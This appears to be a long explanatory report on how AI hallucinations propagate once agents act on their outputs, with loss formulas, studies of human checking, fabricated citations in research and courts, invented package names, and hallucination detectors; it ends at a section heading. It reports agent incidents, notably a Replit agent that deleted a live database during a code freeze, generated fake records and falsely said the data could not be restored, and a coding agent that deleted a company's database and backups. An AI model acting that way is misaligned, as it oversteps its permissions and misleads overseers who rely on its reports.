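In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through chains of five agents. They chose claims from FEVER that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text and had to write "a concise verified summary" of it, although it had nothing to check the text against. Some chains used one model throughout, and others used five different models in a fixed order. All the models were small and open, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

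The researchers then repeated the experiment with a record attached to each claim of its source, evidence and history, and whether it had support. A classifier compared the final text with the original claim.

| After five agents | Same meaning as the original | Share of details with no support in the original or the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One model, text only | 63% | 31% |
| Five models, text only | 31% | 59% |
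| One model, with the record | 97% | 2% |
| Five models, with the record | 96% | 3% |

Without the record, many claims changed meaning, but at an uneven pace. In the chains with one model, a quarter of the claims had changed meaning after the first agent, and the next four agents changed only another 12%. In the mixed chain, the largest drop came at Mistral 7B, the fourth model, where the share of claims that kept their original meaning fell from 79% to 42%. The models always ran in the same order, so the drop may be due to Mistral or to the text it received from the earlier models. The result doesn't show that mixing models is dangerous in itself.

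The record's effect is large, but its cause is unclear. Agents with the record also had to return the claim in a separate labelled field, which may have led them to copy it instead of summarising it. Testing a chain with the same fields but no information about support would separate the effect of the fields from that of the support information. Cao and Dou leave that kind of test to future work.

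An unsupported claim also remains unsupported when agents pass it on unchanged. The record helps only if it arrives intact and something acts on it. In the mixed chain, Mistral returned a complete record for 65% of claims. The next agent did so for almost all of them, but this score measures only whether an agent preserved what it received, not whether the record survived every step. Storing the record in the surrounding software, where no model can rewrite it, would be safer.

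In the refund run, the 90-day rule would then have been marked as having no source when it reached the payment step. Cao and Dou's framework doesn't block such claims, so the airline would still have to program the refund tool to reject them.

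## What changes when an output is acted on

Suppose an airline's assistant invents a rule in 1% of its replies about refunds. The error rate is the same whether a traveller reads the reply first or an agent acts on it directly, but the expected loss can be very different:

expected loss = N × h × (1 − d) × C

- N is the number of outputs.
- h is the chance that an output contains an invented fact.
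- d is the share of invented facts that somebody or something catches in time.
- C is the average cost of one that gets through.

Hallucination tests measure h, but letting an agent act mostly changes the other three variables. Without a reader, d falls by whatever the reader's doubts contributed. N rises because software works faster than people. At a 1% error rate, a clerk who handles ten requests an hour makes about one mistake every ten hours, while an agent that handles 1,000 an hour makes about 160 between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m.

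C rises if later steps build on the mistake, since one invented rule can lead to a wrong payment, a wrong letter and a wrong note on the customer's file. Zhan and colleagues found that few actions built on an earlier hallucination, but their agents only wrote reports. C also rises when nobody can reverse the action. In *Remediation*, a post about repairing agents' mistakes, Vanlightly gives the example of an email to the wrong person, which the recipient can't unread.

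### Twenty steps with a 2% risk at each

An agent's run contains many outputs, so even a low error rate can spoil a large share of runs. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, with a 2% chance of an invented fact at each, and a check catches 80% of these. The chance that at least one gets through follows in four stages:

1. At any one step, the chance of an invented fact that the check misses is h(1 − d), or 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004.
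2. The chance that a step has no such error is 1 − 0.004 = 0.996.
3. The chance that all 20 steps have none is 0.996²⁰, or about 0.923.
4. The chance that at least one step has an uncaught error is 1 − 0.923, or 7.7%.

For a run of n steps, the formula is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − h(1 − d))ⁿ

With no check, d is zero and the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.

| Steps | No check | Check catches 50% | Check catches 80% |
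|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 33% |

A check that catches 80% of errors lets an agent take about five times as many steps at the same risk. But 80% is optimistic for a judge model. The better of the two judges in the FACTS suite caught about 68% of ungrounded responses, which would leave a 12% chance of at least one uncaught error over 20 steps.

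The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent of each other, as are the check's misses. Real errors probably cluster, because an agent with little information about one airline may make errors at every step that involves it. In the extreme case, 2% of runs would have an invented fact at all 20 steps and the other 98% would have none. The average rate would still be 2% per step, but without a check only 2% of runs would contain an error, rather than 33%.

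Propagation is a different kind of dependence. It doesn't affect the 33% if the evaluator measured the 2% on steps with no earlier error, because it only changes what happens after the first mistake. But it raises the number of errors in a bad run, and so the harm.

A check can also be prone to the same errors as the agent. If the same model writes the claims and checks them, it may accept the 90-day window it invented. A check that caught 80% of a mixed set of errors could then catch far fewer of the errors this agent makes.

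If any uncaught invention leads to one wrong refund of $320, the expected loss per run is 33.2% of $320, or about $106, without the check and about $25 with it. The check saves about $82 per run of 20 steps, so it is worth having if it costs less than about $4 a step, including the time staff spend on false alarms.

If each error does separate damage, the right multiplier is the expected number of uncaught errors, n × h × (1 − d). That is 0.4 per run without the check and 0.08 with it. This average is valid even if the steps aren't independent, so it is safer to use when errors cluster.

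A 7.7% chance of a bad run can be acceptable or far too high, depending on C, the loss a bad run would cause. For a list of restaurants, 20 checks would not be worth the expense. If a bad run meant a wrong payment of $50,000, the expected loss would be about $3,850 per run even with the check.

### How much a reader catches

The difference between showing an output to a person and passing it to an agent depends on how often the person would question it. If people rarely question what they read, replacing them with an agent changes little.

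People who see an AI summary in their search results seldom open its sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, the summary shown above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview, and ended their browsing session more often (26% against 16%).

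Most of these searches probably didn't need checking, and a reader can notice a wrong answer without clicking, so d isn't 1%. The study also doesn't show that the Overviews caused people to click less. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the length and form of the question, but people may ask different things when they want a quick answer.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The task gave the students a reason to check the references, but hover and click rates stayed below 25% for every system. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with poor references.

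The effort of checking is part of the explanation. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) reports that 14 of 21 participants found verifying AI search engines' answers to be extra work. One said that five paragraphs with 300 sources would be no help, because each source would need checking.

Citations can make an answer more convincing even when readers don't open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results to a representative sample of US adults (4,927 people, including the comparison groups). Invented or broken reference links increased trust in the results about as much as valid ones did. Yet *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often a chatbot cites sources predicts neither its accuracy nor whether its answers have support.

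The links had a significant effect for only three of the nine questions that Li and Aral used. People also trusted the same text less when told that AI had written it than when they saw it as an ordinary search result, so they weren't simply credulous.

Checking citations seems to remove unearned trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), some answers had random citations. People who checked these trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (average ratings of 7.55 and 7.73). People who checked citations also gave lower ratings overall, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

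Experts don't always do better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build their confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
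|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the formula, d was about 0.2 for the least experienced readers and a little under 0.5 for the most experienced, even though all of them could see the mammogram. The suggestions were planted, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs.

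Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, similarly reports that 223 health professionals in a simulated study made less accurate diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice. It adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. AI advice may also make people less willing to abstain, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026).

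*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, however, reports a randomised trial in real clinics in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. A classifier could barely tell their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, so they don't seem to have copied its conclusions wholesale. But the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

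Better links can also help people judge claims. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that people could hover over to see how a chatbot had derived each figure. People rated correct claims as more accurate than they did without an explanation. When the display also highlighted inconsistencies, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate. The researchers are cautious about what this means for real decisions, but the results suggest that people will use a check if it is quick.

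A person who reads an output before it is acted on can catch errors, but often misses them. Removing that review changes little if the reader is a customer who would have accepted the reply anyway, but it could multiply the losses if the reader is an experienced employee who knows the refund rules.

### What people let through

Scientific references can be used to count fabrications that people missed, because a reference either exists or doesn't, and at least one author should have opened it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before or without peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

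The audit worked as follows:

1. A program extracted the title of each reference and looked it up in two large catalogues of research. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that probably weren't academic works and cleaned up badly extracted titles, and the program searched again. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. The researchers searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.
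4. They compared the share that was still unmatched with the share before language models came into wide use, and attributed the excess to hallucination.

The last step is necessary because some references have always been impossible to trace, because of typing errors or because the work is obscure. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law.

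From these rates, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. "Roughly 150,000" would be a fairer summary, because the estimate assumes that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. In addition, nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined only a tenth of the papers and appear to have multiplied their count by ten.

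They call the estimate conservative, with good reason. The audit checks only whether a cited title exists, so it misses citations of real papers that don't support the claim. It also accepts any title that several papers cite, so it misses invented references that have spread. However, anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the excess. That is unlikely to be the main cause, because the excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI writing.

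The problem extends beyond a few careless papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. If one of a paper's thirty references is invented, a reader who checks three at random has only a 10% chance of finding it.

Later readers caught few of the invented references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers also found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. These versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references. That share may be too high, because the method can't identify which individual references are invented. Some of those it tracked were probably real but hard to find, and a journal would have no reason to remove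 them.

Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, so an invented reference can get its own entry. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. Someone who looks up an invented reference may find its entry and take it as confirmation that the work exists.

An invented source can enter an official decision. In April 2026, for example, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a child. The written record of the decision relied three times on an invented 2024 case, *R v J*. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. After the CPS disclosed the record in October, the child's lawyers found that *R v J* doesn't exist.

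These details come from Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), which summarises the High Court's judgment in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*. The judgment doesn't mention AI. The Guardian understands that an internet search produced an AI summary containing the fictional case, while the CPS acknowledged an error from "conducting legal research using the internet". The prosecutor told the court that she had meant a real decision from 2009, an explanation the judges called "unsatisfactory".

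The invented case did not change the outcome. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes the judges, who said the issue was whether the legal principles in the record were wrong, and who rejected the criticisms of those principles. But the principles could have been wrong, and the error surfaced only because the other side had lawyers with a reason to check every citation, whereas a traveller who is refused a refund usually has no lawyer.

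The number of such cases is uncertain. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts both suspected and confirmed cases, and misses those that nobody noticed or published. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. In one, a £16 million dispute between oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. But the 25 also include other misuse of AI, such as a police officer having Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement meant to make the judge weep.

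Consultancies and governments have also published reports with false citations. In October 2025, KPMG published a report on AI agents. GPTZero, which makes software that detects AI writing, found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations were accurate, according to the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026). Some of the other 40 were misattributed rather than invented. The OECD's summary is itself AI-generated, so the figure is worth checking against GPTZero's own account. Zhao and colleagues also point to government reports, citing *Science*'s coverage of fake citations in a high-profile US report on children's health.

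In each case, a person could have looked up the source before using it. These cases are evidence that people fail to check, not that agents are dangerous. They also weaken the assumption that a person in the process will keep d high.

### What tools catch and what they let through

An agent has some advantages over a chatbot that affect the same formula. Search lowers h. It halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HALLUHARD. Failed tool calls and tests raise d, often with almost no extra effort. An agent can also check its own work, as GPT-5.1 did when it used a link checker to replace broken links. A log lowers C, because staff who discover one invented rule can search for every payment that relied on it. A person who acts on a bad answer from a chatbot leaves no such record.

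An agent with all of these could do less damage than a chatbot with the same underlying error rate. How much less depends on whether its errors break rules that its tools enforce, because tools catch no other errors.

| Error | What happens | Does the tool expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The code calls a function that doesn't exist | The program stops with an error message | yes |
| The agent installs a package whose invented name nobody has registered | The installation fails | yes |
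| The invented name belongs to an unrelated package | The wrong software is installed | no |
| The agent pays an account number with a digit missing | The bank rejects it | yes |
| The agent pays a valid account that belongs to another customer | The money goes to the wrong person | no |
| The agent applies an invented refund rule to a real booking | The refund goes through | no |

Check digits, which many account numbers contain, would also catch most numbers that a model made up at random, but not a real number copied from the wrong customer's record.

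Even in programming, where tools are strictest, many hallucinations go undetected. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models in six programming languages and found that checking whether packages and imports exist could flag 47% of the code hallucinations. In another 43%, all the code was real, but the comments or explanation made false claims about it. These shares come from one benchmark and may differ in ordinary work. In one example, a model recommended installing a package called pywfm to read oscilloscope files. A package with that name exists, so the installation would succeed, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

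Invented package names are also a security risk. A package is ready-made software that a developer can install with one command from a public registry, and anyone can add a package to the registry. If models repeatedly invent the same name, a criminal can register a package under that name and wait for people to install it. The install command, which previously would have produced a harmless error message, then runs the criminal's code.

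In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on nearly 40,000 Python and JavaScript programming questions each. Churilov then extracted the package names from the answers and looked them up in the live registries.

Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. A 2024 study with the same questions found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the new study, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8%, so open models may have largely caught up. Commercial models improved little by comparison, since the best one in 2024 was already at 3.6%.

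The rate per answer was between 2.2% and 3.4%, close to the 2% per step in the worked example. Churilov did not test coding agents, which can do better because they can look up a package before installing it. The rates also depend on the method. An earlier version of the study relied on old package lists and counted some correct code as invented. Fixing this lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

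All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a single registration could reach users of several companies' models. Registration of invented names seems to be rare so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months. At least one of these contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some people register names to keep them out of criminals' hands. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

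For now, installation would fail for most invented package names, which supports the view that tools catch many errors. But that protection depends on nobody having registered the name, and the agent can't tell from a successful installation that somebody has registered an invented one. A developer who copies the command has a chance to question an unfamiliar package, but *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that an automated coding agent may install it and run the code without anyone having seen the name.

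### Agents that acted on their own errors

Documented cases of an agent doing damage because of an invented fact are harder to find than fake citations. One that fits well involves Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on a user's computer. In July 2025 it was moving a project's files into a new folder. According to *AI agent production disasters*, an informal collection of incidents, this is what happened:

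1. The command to create the folder failed without an error message.
2. The agent did not check that the folder existed and went on as if it did.
3. It issued a separate command to move each file there.
4. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead. Every file therefore received the same name and overwrote the one before it.

Only one file survived. The agent had wrongly assumed that the folder existed, and listing the directory once would have exposed the mistake. Each move finished without an error, so the agent got no further warning. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also lists the case, but qualifies it with the word "reportedly". These accounts offer less evidence than a court judgment or a company's own investigation would.

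In a better-known case from the same month, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The Stack's *You can restart an AI agent. Can you undo what it did?* reports that the agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and that it generated fake user records. No invented fact is known to have caused the deletion. But the agent also wrongly said that the database couldn't be restored, which delayed the recovery, according to the AI Incident Database. This part of the case belongs with the fake citations because the harm came from a person relying on a false statement.

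In a third incident, an agent acted too quickly for any reader to step in, though the incident does not show that hallucination was to blame. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, along with all the backups. This took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task.

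We can't calculate an incident rate from these three cases, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble in the same period. The cases also support a different diagnosis, given in Arthur's *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug*, which reviews sixteen months of public incidents and blames ordinary engineering faults such as overly broad permissions. On this view, the PocketOS agent should never have had access that let it delete the backups, and a lower hallucination rate would not have fixed that fault.

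That argument is persuasive for deleted databases, because most coding tasks don't require the power to delete one. It is less helpful when the agent's job requires the kind of action that can cause harm, such as paying refunds. A $500 limit would stop a refund agent from paying out $5,000 by mistake, but it would still allow a $320 refund based on an invented rule.

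## Checking an output before it is used

To stop a $320 refund based on an invented rule, the airline has to catch the rule after the agent writes it and before the refund tool runs. Unlike a test question, a traveller's request has no known answer to check against, because an airline that already knew the right outcome wouldn't need the agent.

The airline can still look for signs that the model is unsure, work out how much doubt it can accept, and have software or a person check the claims that the payment is based on.

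### Asking the same question ten times

A model that is making something up often gives a different answer each time it is asked, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, relies on this. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes it as sampling several responses to one prompt and treating the variation between them as a sign of hallucination. The method works with any chatbot, but each check requires several extra runs.

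Wording alone is a poor measure of variation, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore compare meanings. In the simplest version of their method, the evaluator does the following:

1. Sample ten answers to the question, with some randomness.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model or a smaller classifier decides this.
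3. Take the share p of answers in each group and calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p.

Suppose the airline asks its model ten times when travellers can claim the bereavement discount. Seven answers allow 90 days after the flight, two allow 30 days, and one allows claims only before travel. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give a score of 2.30. If the airline sends every question that scores above 0.5 to its staff, it will catch this one. The score doesn't show which answer is right, and here only one sample gave the right answer.

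If the old 90-day rule appeared so often in the training text that all ten answers repeat it, there is one group, p is 1, and the entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed.

A detector's AUROC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models tested are now old, and the method sometimes made mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. For example, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", which raised a false alarm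 about a correct answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took wrong answers from four open models, sampled 15 more answers to each question, and called an error consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones. The definition almost guarantees this drop, because consistent errors are those on which the samples agree. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones. If that pattern continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

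### Other signs of doubt

A probe on a model's hidden states needs only one run of the model. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine items, it caught 72% of the invented ones.

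At those rates, the probe still raises many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 names and dates are invented, it flags 36 of them along with 95 genuine ones, so only about one flag in four is correct. The labels are also imperfect. They came from a model with web search, which caught 81% of the errors the researchers planted and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

Customers of closed models can't read those models' hidden states. But probes worked nearly as well on text written by other models, so an airline could run a closed model's reply through an open model and use the open model's probe.

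Long answers cause another problem for sampling. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower on invented claims that directly followed another invented claim than on the first in a series. A plausible reason is that once the model has written a false claim, it keeps what follows consistent with it. The study covers only small models and has a single author. To check paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask the model those questions afresh, which may avoid some of this effect.

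Published scores for detectors are often too high. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-tested several detectors that earlier researchers had evaluated with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. When a judge model labelled the wrong answers instead, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58. (The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure. Dividing by the original figure, as is usual, gives 31%.) Semantic entropy still did fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.76 on one model and 0.71 on the other, but simple measures of answer length did about as well.

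Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a different fault in four of six test sets, whose prompts contain both the right and the wrong answer. On one of these, a program that compared the two texts without looking at the model scored 0.98. The researchers then ran 22 detectors on the two sets without this fault. On HaluBench, only two probes trained on labelled examples did reliably better than chance, with scores of up to 0.91. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied passages, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

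Each of those sets had only 500 items, so the study could have missed a weak signal. But of the six, RAGTruth is the closest to the task of an assistant that answers from policy pages, and the airline would do better to compare that assistant's reply with the page.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest method is to ask the model for the percentage chance that its output is correct, but the figures are often too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The model was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher chances to the problems it did solve. Part of the overconfidence may come from the selection, since a model that picks problems by its own estimates will pick many that it has overestimated.

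Newer models aren't always better at estimating whether their answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than several older models.

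Agents' outputs are even harder to check. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had leading models from six companies answer questions from a folder of synthetic financial documents. The models got 83% to 89% right when the folder held only the relevant files, and 68% to 81% when it also held irrelevant ones. According to Sánchez, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The test had only 41 questions, and some of its conclusions depend on how the answers were graded.

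A model's confidence seems to be much more informative at the end of a task than partway through. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Confidence at the last step separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities did better than 0.60. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another (8.5 times per run on one benchmark), so their early confidence was about a path they later dropped. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low.

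In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and that averaging over all steps hid overconfidence late in the run. They also proved that an agent can be well calibrated at each step but badly calibrated about the whole run, because errors at different steps are related.

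A refund agent should therefore give a confidence figure for the whole case just before it calls the refund tool, when it has all its evidence. The end of the run would be too late, because the money would already have been sent.

The airline could also repeat the run with a dummy refund tool and see whether the agent reaches the same decision. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tried this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Agreement between repeated runs was often the best predictor of success. Among the methods that need little compute, asking the model to assess its own run was the best in most settings. No method was reliable for every model and task. The airline set had only 50 tasks, and many scores could be off by 0.10 either way.

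### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a right action gains G, a wrong one loses L, and passing the case to staff counts as zero. If the agent is right with probability c, acting is worth

c × G − (1 − c) × L

on average. This is above zero when

c > L / (L + G)

The logic is the same as in tests that deduct points for errors, but here the penalty comes from real costs. Suppose each case the agent handles correctly saves $8 of staff time:

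| Action | Average loss if wrong | Act only above |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply that staff will rewrite anyway | $2 | 20% |
| Pay $320, if the airline recovers three-quarters of wrong payments | $80 | 90.9% |
| Pay $320 with no way to recover it | $320 | 97.6% |
| Pay $50,000 with no way to recover it | $50,000 | 99.98% |

One model can therefore need four different thresholds in the same company. Refusing a claim is also an action and needs its own threshold. A wrong refusal costs the traveller $320 but appears as a saving in the airline's accounts. If the airline leaves the traveller's loss out of L, the formula will be biased towards refusing people with valid claims.

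The rule works only if c is accurate. Suppose the agent reports 98% confidence, just above the threshold, on each of 1,000 refunds of $320, so under the rule it pays them all. If it is right 98% of the time, the airline saves $7,840 in staff time and loses $6,400 in wrong refunds, a net gain of $1,440. If it is right only 82% of the time, the airline saves $6,560 and loses $57,600.

Search can make a model more confident in its wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a small model got wrong both with and without tools. On one set, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 86% without search and 97% after training to use search. On mathematics problems, access to a code tool lowered confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 89%. The researchers attribute the difference to search results being noisy, while code gives definite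 feedback. The model had only 3 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. The refund agent shows how search could raise confidence, since the old help page it found seemed to confirm a rule it had made up.

The airline can use past cases to correct the stated confidence figures. It groups the cases by stated confidence, has staff check them, and replaces each figure with the share of cases in that group that were right. If cases marked 98% were right 82% of the time, the agent should treat "98%" as 82% and pass such cases on. Scores such as semantic entropy need the same conversion because they aren't probabilities.

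Confidence scores need to be accurate near the threshold, and an average can hide whether they are. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested reasoning with proofs and found the same average calibration error, 0.12, for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1. At their highest confidence level, however, the error was less than 0.01 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. An airline with a high threshold would care only about the second comparison.

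High thresholds also require a lot of evidence. To be 95% sure that the outputs in a group of cases are right more than 97.6% of the time, the airline would need about 120 cases with no errors. For the $50,000 payment, it would need nearly 19,000 error-free cases. No confidence score is likely to be proven that reliable, so large payments need a different kind of safeguard.

### Checks outside the model

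Software can check some claims without relying on the model's confidence.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the booking number | A number that doesn't exist | Another customer's real booking |
| Match a quotation to the policy page | A rule with no source | A real sentence that the agent misapplies |
| Have a second model read the full page | A claim that the page contradicts or doesn't contain | Mistakes that both models make |
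| Compare the reply with the payment log | "We have sent your refund" when no payment went out | A payment made for a bad reason |

Lookups take little computation and are exact if the list is reliable. The airline's booking system is reliable, and the program can also compare the name and flight on the booking with the traveller's, which would catch most mix-ups between customers. Public lists are weaker evidence because an invented reference can have its own entry on Google Scholar, and a criminal can register an invented package name. Even a perfect lookup, like the link checker that GPT-5.1 used, shows only that something exists.

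A quotation check goes further. The refund tool can be set to run only if the agent supplies a sentence from the policy and the address of the page. A program then searches the saved copy of the page for that sentence, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation.

In the run that wrongly paid $320, the agent had nothing to quote when it first stated the 90-day rule, but by the time it called the refund tool, it had found the old help page and could have quoted that. The check would have stopped the payment only if it had been limited to current policy pages. It should also require a quotation for each condition, because the fare page contains a sentence about a 20% discount that doesn't mention deadlines. Very short quotations shouldn't count either, because "90 days" could come from a page about lost luggage.

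Sánchez calls a link from a claim to its evidence a "receipt" and argues that it is the one thing a person can check before signing. In one incident Sánchez describes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables of figures with invented explanations, so checking only the figures would not have exposed them. The study didn't test whether requiring receipts reduces errors.

A second model can check things that string matching can't, such as whether a sentence about "travel already completed" applies to someone who has flown one leg of a return trip. It should see the full page, not just a search snippet. But even the better judge in the FACTS suite missed about a third of ungrounded responses. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that models released since 2025 give verdicts that match their stated confidence better than older models do, but this consistency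 doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are correct.

Qiu and colleagues found that giving such checkers search results generally helped more than letting them reason for longer, and that weaker models gained the most. In their tests, fine-tuning two small models on planted errors raised their scores on similar errors but lowered their scores on other English texts and agent runs.

The results also show why an airline should test a checker on true statements as well as false ones. Qwen3-8B scored 96% on English descriptions of things that don't exist, but all of those descriptions were false, so a checker that marked everything false would have scored 100%. On a balanced mix of true and altered passages about real things, the same model scored 54%.

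A checker may also share the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got consistently wrong, which is a good reason to check with a different model. But the checker's size may matter as much as who made it. In detecting Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors, a probe on that model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.83, while probes on a Qwen and a Llama about ten times as large both scored 0.87.

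These questions tested memory. If both models read the same outdated page, they will probably agree, whoever built them.

Suppose two checkers each miss 32% of invented rules. If their misses are unrelated, only about 10% of invented rules get past both. If they miss the same ones, 32% get past both, and the second checker catches nothing the first one missed. The airline can find out which case is closer by running both checkers on a few hundred known errors and counting those that neither catches.

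### When a person has to approve

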